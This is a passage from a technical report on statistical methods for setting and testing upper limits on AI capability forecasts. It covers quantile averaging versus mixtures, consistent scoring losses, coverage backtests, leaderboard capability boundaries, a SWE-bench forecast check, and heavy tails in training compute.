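The calibration test rejects the two forecasts with the lowest loss and accepts the one with the highest. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on such tests may therefore favour the forecast that reacts most slowly to a crisis. A capability forecaster who judged limits by coverage alone could make the same mistake. It is better to start with the forecast that discriminates well and then correct its coverage. Correcting HAR would reduce its loss to about 3.75, while correcting the 250-day quantile would reduce its loss only to 5.04. These figures assume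 the forecaster can estimate the correction accurately, which is much easier with fourteen years of daily returns than with a few dozen AI models.

### Averaging limits or averaging distributions

A forecaster who fits every curve at the 0.95 level and then averages the curves is averaging quantiles. The alternative is to average probabilities, which requires a whole distribution from each curve. The forecaster combines these distributions into a mixture, also known as a linear pool, and takes the mixture's 0.95 quantile.

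If two equally likely forecasts are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 4, their 0.95 quantiles are 1.645 and 5.645, which average about 3.65. The 0.95 quantile of their mixture is higher. Practically all outcomes above it must come from the higher forecast, which has half the probability, so 10 percent of that forecast's outcomes must exceed it to make 5 percent overall. This puts the mixture's quantile at 4 + 1.28, or about 5.28. If the mixture is true, the averaged quantile of 3.65 lies above nearly all outcomes from the lower forecast but only 36 percent of those from the higher one, so its coverage is about 68 percent.

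Averaging all the quantiles of these two forecasts gives a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The mixture has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2.2, because it also includes the disagreement between the forecasts. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the difference with two other normal distributions. Their quantile average always has a single peak, and its tails are generally thinner than those of either component, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants an upper limit.

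For AI progress, the size of the problem depends on the forecast horizon. The next table shows the results of both methods for the sigmoid and the exponential from the invented frontier, with equal weights and a scatter of 5 points around each curve.

| Years ahead | Average of the 0.95 quantiles | Its coverage if the mixture is true | 0.95 quantile of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183.4 | 92% | 184.8 |
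| 2 | 201.1 | 54% | 214.5 |
| 3 | 226.7 | 50% | 263.9 |

After one year the choice hardly matters. After two years, outcomes exceed the averaged limit nearly half the time, even though each curve's own limit would be correct if that curve were right. Cross-validation on past data would not reveal this, because the two curves nearly coincide over that period.

A weakness of the mixture is that its limit can depend heavily on small weights. If the exponential has a weight of 10 percent, the mixture's limit two years ahead is 208.1, while the average of the quantiles is 189.0. Reducing the weight to 4 percent lowers the mixture's limit to 189.3, because the exponential alone can no longer produce exceedances 5 percent of the time. The same threshold gives the mixture one advantage over averaging quantiles. If the set includes a hyperbola that has already gone to infinity, the mixture's 0.95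 limit stays finite as long as the hyperbola's weight is below 5 percent.

The weights in a mixture should therefore be the probabilities that each curve is right. Cross-validated weights are chosen to make an average of quantiles predict well, so they are not these probabilities, and they are often zero for some curves.

Several statisticians nevertheless prefer to average quantiles, because a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove a general version of this result, which they trace to Hora (2004). If a forecast is calibrated, the probabilities it gave to values at or below each past outcome are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. A mixture's probability is the average of its components' probabilities, and averaging pulls it towards the middle unless the components always agree. Too few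 outcomes then land in the mixture's tails, so its limits are too cautious.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of three independent parts and some noise, and each of three forecasters knows one part. Each forecaster correctly reports a wide distribution to allow for the two unknown parts. Averaging their means removes some of this uncertainty, so the combined forecast has an expected squared error of only 2.83. The expected variance is 4.17 for the mixture and 3.5 for the quantile average, so both are too wide. In this example, a 0.95 limit from averaging quantiles has a coverage of about 96.7 percent, which does the planner little harm. Leaving out the disagreement between the two normal forecasts above did far more harm, cutting coverage to 68 percent.

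The evidence on real forecasts is mixed. In the same paper, mixtures of exchange-rate forecasts were significantly too wide for two of four currencies, while mixtures of US inflation forecasts showed no significant miscalibration. *Forecast combinations* cites Busetti (2017), who found that averaging quantiles did better than mixing when the individual forecasts had large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that quantile averages can be too narrow when the component forecasts are. It recommends testing both methods on the application at hand and proposes a compromise between them.

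Whether to average quantiles or use a mixture depends on whether each component's distribution is already wide enough to reflect its uncertainty. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) averaged quantiles because it had already calibrated each component's coverage. Growth curves usually don't meet this condition. They all use the same data, and the interval around each one assumes that its formula is right, so no single curve includes the uncertainty about which formula to use. For limits two or more years ahead, a mixture is the safer choice. Averaging quantiles becomes more reasonable if the forecaster has widened each curve's distribution to match its actual errors at that horizon, but few AI data sets are long enough for that.

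### Scoring an upper limit

The simplest measure of calibration is the signed coverage error, which is the observed coverage minus the stated level. It is negative when outcomes exceeded the limit too often and positive when the limit was too high. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate capability boundaries in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* and calculate this error separately for different ranges of training compute. They report it alongside the pinball loss because an average loss hides both the direction of the errors and the compute levels where they occur. In the example with small and frontier models, the single limit has an overall coverage error of zero, but an error of −5 percentage points for frontier models and +5 for small ones.

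To rank two limits that both have the right coverage, the forecaster also needs a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the intended quantity. Statisticians call such a loss consistent for that quantity.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows what can happen otherwise. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. The statistician knows how the data arise and forecasts the true mean for each day, the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. These are their average losses:

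| Loss | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error, the one loss here that is consistent for the mean. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and in these skewed data it is less than half the mean. The pessimist therefore narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, even though the statistician knows the process perfectly.

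The same mismatch would make a good upper limit look bad. In the earlier example of a single frontier model, the central forecast was 174 and the correct 0.95 limit was 182.9. The average absolute error is 4.3 for the central forecast and 9.1 for the limit. Quantiles and expectiles also need different losses, as the same example shows:

| Forecast | Average pinball loss at 0.95 | Average asymmetric squared loss at 0.95 |
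|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile (182.9) | 0.56 | 5.8 |
| 0.95 expectile (180.1) | 0.65 | 4.8 |

Quantile curves tend to score better on the pinball loss and expectile curves on the asymmetric squared loss, so a forecaster who compares them has to decide first which quantity the planner wants. If the planner wants the limit with 95 percent coverage, the forecaster should convert the expectile to the matching quantile and score both with the pinball loss.

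The pinball loss is not the only consistent loss for a quantile. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that, under mild conditions, all the others are weighted combinations of simple losses, one for each threshold θ. For a limit x and an outcome y, the simple loss is

- 1 − τ if y ≤ θ < x,
- τ if x ≤ θ < y,
- 0 otherwise.

This corresponds to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a defence is needed only if capability passes θ, and the planner builds it when the limit x is above θ. The loss is 1 − τ for building it unnecessarily and τ for failing to build it when needed. The planner minimises expected loss by building whenever the τ-quantile exceeds θ. The ordinary pinball loss adds up these losses over all thresholds, weighting each equally.

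Two imperfect forecasts can rank differently at different thresholds θ. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting the average simple loss against θ, in a plot called a Murphy diagram. If one forecast has the lower loss at every threshold, it is better under every consistent loss. If the lines cross, a planner whose defences fail at 183 should choose the forecast with the lower loss near 183.

Forecast rankings can also depend on whether METR's time horizon is measured in hours or log hours. The pinball loss is consistent for a quantile on both scales, but the longest horizons affect the loss much more in hours.

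### How little a short record proves

With 20 independent limits at the 95 percent level, the expected number of exceedances is one. The binomial distribution gives the chances of passing or failing such a check:

| True coverage | At most one exceedance in 20 | Four or more exceedances in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 74% | 2% |
| 90% | 39% | 13% |
| 85% | 18% | 35% |

At most one exceedance is therefore about four times as likely if coverage is 95 percent as if it is 85 percent. A planner who initially thought these two equally likely should, after seeing such a record, put the probability of 95 percent coverage at about 81 percent. That still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that outcomes exceed the limit three times as often as stated.

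Formal tests have the same difficulty. Kupiec's test of coverage, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets it out, compares the probability of the record under the stated coverage with its probability under the observed coverage. For x exceedances in n forecasts of a 0.95 limit, the statistic is

LR = −2 ln [0.95^(n−x) · 0.05^x / ((1 − x/n)^(n−x) · (x/n)^x)],

and the test rejects the limit at the usual 5 percent significance level if LR is above 3.84. Three exceedances in 20, three times the promised rate, give only 2.8. Zero exceedances give 2.1, and the test cannot reject a limit for being too high until the record contains at least 38 forecasts. With a shorter record, even the absurd limit of 300 from the earlier example would pass.

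An exact one-sided binomial test needs 52 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that true coverage is 85 percent instead of 95 percent. It needs more than 150 to have the same chance of detecting that true coverage is 90 percent.

Higher levels require far longer records because the tests rely mainly on exceedances. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes that only about six exceedances of a 0.999 limit are expected in 6,000 observations. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) used simulations of 572 trading days to measure how often a joint test of coverage and independence detects moderate clustering, where one exceedance makes another more likely. The test detected clustering 84 percent of the time when the expected exceedance rate was 5 percent, but only 43 percent of the time when the rate was 1 percent. A forecaster of AI progress could also publish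 a 0.80 limit, which would provide more exceedances for testing. However, if the shape of the upper tail is uncertain, good coverage at 0.80 is only weak evidence of good coverage at 0.95.

All these calculations for 20 limits assume that exceedances are independent. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) explains that the number of exceedances follows a binomial distribution only if they are independent over time. Forecasts of one AI frontier usually cover overlapping periods. If a forecaster issues a one-year limit every month, two consecutive forecasts share eleven months of progress, and a single breakthrough can push the frontier above many limits in a row. Twenty such forecasts span 31 months, enough for only two non-overlapping one-year periods. Several models released in the same month also provide less evidence than the same number spread over years, because they tend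 to share the same advances.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 20 overlapping forecasts fall into four groups of five, and that the limits in each group either all hold or all fail. The chance of at most one exceedance is then 81 percent if coverage is 95 percent and 52 percent if it is 85 percent. That result is therefore only 1.6 times as likely under 95 percent coverage as under 85 percent, compared with about four times for independent forecasts.

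The number of separate periods is thus a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of forecasts. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves was long enough for three separate six-month periods. If a forecaster had issued a 0.95 limit for each, the chance of all three holding would have been 86 percent if the true coverage was 95 percent, and 61 percent if it was 85 percent.

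## Upper-tail methods tested on language-model data

There are too few forecasts for frontier models to show whether a method is well calibrated, but public leaderboards of smaller language models provide much longer records. Zhang and colleagues used these leaderboards for the closest existing test of an upper limit on AI capability. They used one period's models to fit a capability boundary, the 0.98 quantile of benchmark scores at each level of training compute. They then checked how many of the next period's models exceeded it.

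Zhang and colleagues offer this boundary to developers who want to know what accuracy they can realistically expect from a compute budget. A planner would use it as an upper limit on that accuracy.

### The data and the curves

The main data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face closed in March 2025. It covers six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (logic and language puzzles), MATH Lvl 5 (hard mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge).

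Most of the models are variants of a few base models. A developer produces a base model in an expensive first stage called pre-training, and others then adapt it in cheaper post-training. Zhang and colleagues counted only pre-training compute, so all variants of a base model have the same compute. Up to June 2024, ten base models had at least ten variants each. Of these 436 variants, 299 were based on Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. The data are therefore informative about how much post-training varies, but they cover few levels of compute.

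Zhang and colleagues compared four curves, with z as the base-10 logarithm of compute:

- a constant, which ignores compute;
- bins, with a separate constant for each range of compute;
- a sigmoid, y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), where β cannot be negative;
- an I-spline, which replaces a + βz with a flexible curve that can bend but never falls.

They fitted the curves with a smoothed pinball loss,

(1/κ)·ln(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)·u,

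where u is the score minus the boundary, τ = 0.98 and κ = 50. The smoothing removes the kink at zero and also raises the boundary slightly. The minimiser is the 0.98 quantile of the scores after adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. If the scores at some level of compute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 98.5 percent of them fall below it.

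The models fall into four periods: up to June 2024, and each of the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. Each curve was fitted to one period and tested on the next, giving three tests per benchmark. The table shows averages over these tests and the six benchmarks. Calibration error is the absolute difference between observed coverage and 98 percent, in percentage points.

| Curve | Pinball loss × 1,000, same period | Pinball loss × 1,000, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
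|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Bins | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

All three curves that use compute beat the constant on both measures, so compute helps prediction. The choice among those three matters much less. The sigmoid and the I-spline have nearly the same loss in the next period, and their 0.2-point difference in calibration error is too small to rank them without standard errors. The sigmoid is a sensible default because it is simpler.

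### How large an error of two points is

Only 2 percent of models should exceed the boundary. If coverage is 2.2 points too low, 4.2 percent exceed it, about twice the intended share.

Coverage can't exceed 100 percent, so it can be too high by at most 2 points. An average error of 2.2 therefore means that coverage was too low by more than 2 points in at least some places. Setting the limit at 100 percent for every model would give a calibration error of exactly 2.0, slightly better than the sigmoid's. But its pinball loss would be much higher, about 12 on the table's scale if the average score were 40 percent, compared with 4.9 for the sigmoid.

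Part of the error is due to chance, because some compute ranges contain few models. In a range with 50 models, even a perfect boundary would have an average error of about 1.5 points. The sigmoid's error was 1.8 points in the period used for fitting and rose by only 0.4 in the following period, so on average the boundary carried over well from one quarter to the next.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points, so between 0 and 4 percent of new models exceeded the boundary. Too many models exceeded it on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, especially in the earliest test. The largest errors occurred in a few ranges of medium to high compute. Errors at high compute matter most for planning because that range is closest to the frontier.

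### How far the mathematics boundary moved

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a 0.98 boundary that depends on model size and release date:

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg.

Here q is the boundary, logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ is a smooth trend in time t, and g is 1 late in the data and 0 before. The last term lets the advantage of large models change. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end on MATH Lvl 5, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro.

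This is a serious problem for a limit based on compute alone. The compute boundary for MATH Lvl 5, fitted to all four leaderboard periods together, is 54 percent at 10^24 FLOP. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments) uses about that much compute, at six operations per parameter per token. The comparison with the size-and-date fit is rough, because that fit also includes models released after the leaderboard closed. But a planner relying on the 54 percent figure could have been 40 points too low, even with no increase in compute.

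Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 models from outside the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They report that the old boundaries stayed above the best new scores almost everywhere except on MATH Lvl 5, where the boundary advanced mainly at high compute. This is reassuring if the boundaries are used as upper limits, but it doesn't show that they are well calibrated. About 48 of 2,400 models should exceed a correct 0.98 limit, so a limit above nearly all of them is probably too high for this group.

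A stable boundary can also mean that a benchmark has stopped measuring progress. On the leaderboard's first version, scores on several of the six benchmarks jumped between the first two periods. By the third, all six were saturated, and extra compute brought little or no gain on any except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that models had seen the questions in training.

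None of these tests required real extrapolation. The next-period tests covered only models within the range of compute already seen, and at most about three months ahead. Forecasting next year's frontier limit requires extending the curve to perhaps five times more compute, where the sigmoid and the I-spline may disagree.

There is less evidence from frontier models. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary rose clearly with compute, and the sigmoid and the I-spline gave similar fits. On MATH Lvl 5 and a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, they found no gain from compute. For benchmarks like these two, a forecaster has no reason to expect a compute curve to predict better than a constant.

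### Why they did not use the best score

Zhang and colleagues reject the highest score at each level of compute as the boundary, partly because it depends on how many models people train. If scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten models scores about 65 on average and the best of a hundred about 75, even with the same technology. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a curve through the highest scores has no stated coverage that anyone could check later.

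The other reasons concern luck and cheating. A developer wants to know what a competent team can reliably achieve, and one exceptional model does not show that. An adapted version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83 percent on BBH and 48 percent on MATH Lvl 5, while the next-best versions of the same base model scored 36 and 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they observe that other developers usually reproduce real improvements, while an isolated high score may come from leaked questions.

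These reasons are good for a developer but weaker for a planner. If 1,000 models are released, about 20 should exceed a boundary set at the 0.98 quantile, and the dangerous model may be among them. For a 95 percent chance that none of 1,000 independent models exceeds a limit, each must have a 99.995 percent chance of staying below it. Nobody can estimate such an extreme quantile from a few hundred models without strong assumptions about the tail.

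A quantile also depends on who uploads models. If hobbyists doubled the number of models by adding weak ones, the cutoff for the top 1 percent would fall to the former cutoff for the top 2 percent, even though the best teams could do as much as before.

### What tuning and sampling reveal

In one experiment relevant to cross-validation, Zhang and colleagues randomly split each period's models into two halves and used the held-out half to choose the smoothing parameter κ and the strength of a penalty on the curve's constants. Coverage and loss in the following period were essentially the same as with their default settings. They argue that a curve with so few constants hardly overfits, and that the main difficulty is the change from one period to the next, which a random split within a period cannot reveal.

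This is a reason to be cautious about choosing averaging weights by random splits, but the evidence is only indirect, because the two settings affect the fit much less than the weights of very different growth curves would.

They also tested how many models a forecaster needs to evaluate. Their algorithm picks the models that most reduce uncertainty in the fitted sigmoid relative to their size, with a bonus for covering every range of compute. About 20 percent of the full evaluation budget gave nearly the same boundaries as all the data, and 5 percent was enough for GPQA and MuSR. Many of the thousands of models therefore add little information about the curve, as one would expect when most are variants of a few base models.

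### Intervals for a new model in a known family

Instead of fitting a boundary directly, a forecaster can model the whole distribution of scores and read the upper limit off it. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, did this for 285 models from 170 families on twelve benchmarks. They describe each model by four hidden skills:

skills = family ability + β × (log size, log training data, and their product).

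The skills determine the expected score on each benchmark through an S-shaped curve that starts at the score that guessing would give. Actual scores vary around the expected score according to a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100 percent.

To build an interval, Cai and colleagues repeatedly draw plausible values for the constants and the family's ability, and then draw a score. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the simulated scores, so its upper end is a 0.975 limit for the new model's own score, which is the kind of limit the planner needs. They found that most of the interval's width comes from the scatter of scores rather than uncertainty about the constants.

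Cai and colleagues tested the method on roughly ten models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, after fitting it to smaller members of the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores, although those for GPQA and MuSR were wide. Ten models and twelve benchmarks give at most about 120 intervals, of which six should miss. The reported result is compatible with that, but the paper does not give the exact coverage or count scores above the intervals separately from scores below them.

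The test was also easier than forecasting. It withheld models by identity, not by date, so the fit could include models released after the ones it predicted. The fit also included smaller models from the same family, which showed how good that family was. For a new family, the method has to assume that the family's ability comes from the spread of earlier families, centred on their average. If the new generation is trained better, the method's limit will probably be too low.

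### Bayesian extrapolation of training curves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, come closest to averaging over curve shapes. They generated 1.6 million synthetic scaling curves from two formulas, including curves with breaks or a stretch where performance gets worse. They trained a neural network to take the start of a curve and return a probability distribution for the rest. Because the training curves have different shapes, the forecast reflects uncertainty about the shape as well as the constants.

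Training the network on both formulas gave smaller errors than training it on either alone for three of four collections of real curves. The log-likelihood, which also measures how realistic the uncertainty is, hardly improved over the better single formula and was worse on one collection. Allowing breaks improved the log-likelihood on three of the four. The gain from mixing therefore depended on which shapes were in the set, as it does when averaging growth curves.

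The calibration of Lee and colleagues' method was less impressive. They measured it by the mean squared difference between stated and observed frequencies. Their method had the lowest error on three of the four collections, and a Bayesian fit of a single formula did better on image classification. But the method's errors still ranged from 0.051 to 0.115. Their square roots give typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points, far too large for a planner who needs to distinguish 95 percent coverage from 85 percent.

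The method also excludes the event that a planner fears most, a later break in a curve whose error is still falling at the last observation. Lee and colleagues leave such breaks out of their synthetic curves because they consider them too hard to predict. Their real curves mostly track one kind of system as its training data or training time grows, and are much more regular than a frontier to which competing companies keep adding new methods.

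### A forecast for early 2026 and what happened

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for AI agents to fix, and their predictions can be checked against actual scores. They first compared six methods on 38 older models by expanding-window validation. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models in percentage points.

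| Starting point | Directly to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Elo is a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. PC-1 is a single score that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from date, then benchmark scores from Elo, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. They fitted a straight line for the first step and a sigmoid for the second. Some test windows covered only two months, so the comparison gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

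For January 2026 they predicted 54 percent with low elicitation and 87 percent with high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model through prompts, tools and extra computation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with their simple agent program and 62 percent with the best public one. The two predictions are central forecasts for different set-ups, not the lower and upper ends of one interval.

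The best score at the end of 2025 was 81 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives 80.9 percent as the record in late February. The high-elicitation forecast, which was meant to track the public frontier, was therefore about 6 points too high. That is within the method's typical error on past data, but one outcome below a central forecast is no evidence that an upper limit is well calibrated.

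Other forecasters overestimated progress on the same benchmark. The median answer in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was 88 percent for the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the *AI 2027* scenario put the score at 85 percent by mid-2025, when the best model reached 74.5 percent. But Epoch AI found that the surveyed forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, so a planner can't correct every AI forecast in the same direction.

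By September 2026, Vals AI's archived *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program. Pimpale and colleagues had expected low-elicitation agents to reach 90 percent only in January 2028. The agent programs are not identical, but a simple set-up passed that level at least sixteen months earlier than forecast. For high elicitation, their 95 percent interval for reaching 90 percent ran nearly two years, from October 2025 to September 2027, and the crossing fell inside it.

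The outcome is also hard to interpret because the benchmark is faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and judged 59.4 percent of them seriously flawed, for example because the tests reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve these, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, not the 100 percent that Pimpale and colleagues assumed. The 81 percent score at the end of 2025 may therefore reflect a ceiling more than a slowdown.

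But a score of 97 percent leaves only 15 problems unsolved, so Claude Opus 5 must have solved at least 67 of those 82. Perhaps many flaws were less serious than the auditors thought, or the model had learned the answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores also depend on the set-up, and the same page notes that they rose significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its testing software in February 2026. A forecaster should specify the agent program and the problem set along with the limit, or the outcome may depend on who runs the test.

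### The comparisons nobody has published

These studies leave gaps exactly where a forecaster has to choose between methods.

| Comparison | Closest evidence on language models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile or expectile curves | Zhang and colleagues fit only quantiles, at one level | Both kinds of curve at matched coverage on the same models |
| Cross-validated or equal weights | Lee and colleagues mix two formulas inside one network | Either kind of average for curves of frontier progress |
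| Asymmetric loss or an ordinary trend plus a margin | Zhang and colleagues compare losses on synthetic data, without adding a margin | Both methods at the same stated coverage on real scores |
| Upper limits beyond the compute already seen | Cai and colleagues predict larger models in known families | Coverage for new frontier models |

The most important comparison is with an ordinary trend plus a margin, which a forecaster would otherwise use. In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example, a sigmoid fitted with squared errors runs well below the true upper edge of the data, while one fitted with pinball loss follows it closely. This is unsurprising, because a squared-error fit runs through the middle of the data and needs an added margin to serve as an upper limit.

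The ordinary trend with a margin added could well be competitive. Only about nine of the 436 models counted in the first period should lie above a 0.98 boundary, and those few have a large influence on all four constants of the sigmoid. An ordinary fit would use every model to estimate the shape and need the tail only to set the margin. But a fixed margin would fail if scores scattered more widely as compute grew. Only a test on real scores can show which problem is worse.

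Such a test would take little work, because Zhang and colleagues have published their new evaluations and the leaderboard scores are public. A researcher could fit the same sigmoid by least squares, add the margin that covers 98 percent of the models in one period, and compare its coverage and pinball loss in the next period with those of Zhang and colleagues' fit. Matched expectiles, equal averages and cross-validated averages could go through the same three tests on each benchmark. The results would still apply mainly to forecasts for small open models one quarter ahead.

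As of December 2026, there is no known test of the whole combination on AI models. Neither the low pinball loss of a single sigmoid on leaderboard data nor the gains from averaging on shipping data are evidence that the combination works.

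## Heavy tails in compute and capability data

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are so likely that some of its moments, such as the variance, are infinite. One or two observations can then outweigh all the others in an average, which is a problem for methods built on averages. Expectile regression usually assumes a finite variance, and the averaging theorem of Gu and colleagues assumes 16 finite moments. Benchmark percentages meet both conditions because no score exceeds 100. Training compute and time horizons in hours have no such ceiling and span many orders of magnitude, so a forecaster has to check whether they meet the conditions.

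### The tail index and what each method needs

Far out in the tail, many heavy-tailed distributions follow a power law,

P(y > x) ≈ c·x^(−1/γ),

where c is a constant and γ is the tail index. (Some authors give that name to 1/γ.) Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 16 if γ = 0.25, by 4 if γ = 0.5 and by only 2 if γ = 1. The average of y^r is finite if r is below 1/γ, so the mean is finite when γ is below 1 and the variance when γ is below 0.5. Normal, exponential and lognormal distributions have γ = 0 and finite moments of every order. For a Student t distribution, γ is 1 divided by the degrees of freedom.

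| Result | What it requires of the outcomes | Values of γ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A quantile exists | Nothing | Any |
| The estimated quantile is roughly normal in large samples | Positive density at the quantile | Any |
| An expectile exists | Finite mean | Below 1 |
| The estimated expectile is roughly normal in large samples | Finite variance | Below 0.5 |
| The averaging theorem of Gu and colleagues | 16 finite moments | Below 1/16 |

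An expectile exists only if the mean is finite. Without a finite mean, the expected distance from any forecast up to the outcomes above it is infinite, so no forecast can balance the two sides. If γ is between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the expectile still exists. Its estimate improves more slowly with more data, however, and the usual standard errors are wrong. With γ = 0.75, the forecaster needs about 16 times as much data to halve the error, instead of the four times needed when the variance is finite.

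Quantile regression does not require the errors to have finite moments, but its normal approximation requires outcomes near the quantile being estimated. Without covariates, the standard error under this approximation is √(τ(1 − τ)/n)/f, where n is the sample size and f is the density of outcomes at the τ-quantile. If f is close to zero, a small change in the data can change the estimate a lot.

The 16-moment condition, by contrast, seems to be needed only for the proof. Switching from one forecast to another changes the pinball loss by no more than the distance between the two forecasts, however extreme the outcome is, so the excess loss in the theorem can be finite even if the outcomes have no mean. For the expectile loss, the change grows in proportion to the outcome, so a finite mean is enough. Yu and colleagues also proved their version without the 16-moment condition. Failing this condition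 is therefore not a reason to reject cross-validated weights, although none of this shows that they work well on heavy-tailed data.

### Expectiles can fall on either side of the quantile

How far an extreme expectile lies from the quantile at the same level depends on γ. If the forecast θ is very high, nearly all outcomes lie below it, at an average distance close to θ itself. When an outcome does exceed θ, a power law makes the average excess θ·γ/(1 − γ). With τ close to 1, the balance condition for expectiles becomes

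(1 − τ)·θ ≈ P(y > θ)·θ·γ/(1 − γ),

which gives P(y > θ) ≈ (1 − τ)·(1/γ − 1). Outcomes therefore exceed the expectile 1/γ − 1 times as often as they exceed the quantile. Converting these chances into levels with the power law gives

expectile / quantile → (1/γ − 1)^(−γ) as τ → 1.

Bellini, Klar and colleagues (2014) derived this limit in *Generalized quantiles as risk measures*. Daouia, Girard and Stupfler (2018) used it in *Estimation of tail risk based on extreme expectiles* to estimate expectiles too extreme to observe directly in the data.

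The limit can be a poor approximation at τ = 0.95. The next table compares it with exact values for the simplest power law, P(y > x) = x^(−1/γ) for x above 1.

| γ | Limiting ratio | Exact ratio at τ = 0.95 | Chance of exceeding the 0.95 expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.20 | 3.5% |
| 0.75 | 2.28 | 2.43 | 1.5% |

For γ = 0.25, the expectile is 4 percent below the quantile, not the 24 percent that the derivation gives. Even at τ = 0.999, the gap is only 17 percent. The average distance below the forecast is closer to θ minus the mean than to θ, the value used in the derivation, and the mean is not negligible at these levels.

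The ratio also depends on the scale's zero point. Adding 100 points to every score on a capability index would move the ratio closer to 1 without changing the chance that a model exceeds either limit. A forecaster using an index should compare those chances and ignore the ratio. Either comparison requires an estimate of γ.

### Is training compute heavy-tailed?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes the distribution of training compute across notable models as heavy-tailed, with a few models at the frontier and many far below it, but gives no tail index. Kumar and Manning (2025) also give none in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They avoided fitting a standard distribution because they could not tell which, if any, suits the data, but they report a regularity from which a rough tail index can be derived.

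Let m be a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run. Kumar and Manning found that models of size m or smaller account for about m^k of all training compute that year, with k between 0.9 and 1.1 from 2017 to 2023. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use 90 percent of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten down use 9 percent. The smaller models use a tenth as much compute each on average, so the two groups contain the same number of models.

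For a power law, k = 1 − 1/γ, so k = 0.9 means γ = 10, and k = 1 means a tail heavier than any power law. The data set makes the tail look heavier than it is, because it misses many small models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 met its notability criteria. To allow for such gaps, Kumar and Manning also tried values of k down to 0.5. Even k = 0.5 gives γ = 2, and a power law with that γ has no finite mean if it continues without limit.

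Their counts of models close to the largest run to date provide a second check:

| Year | Within a factor of 3.2 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 2021 | 4 | 19 | 27 |
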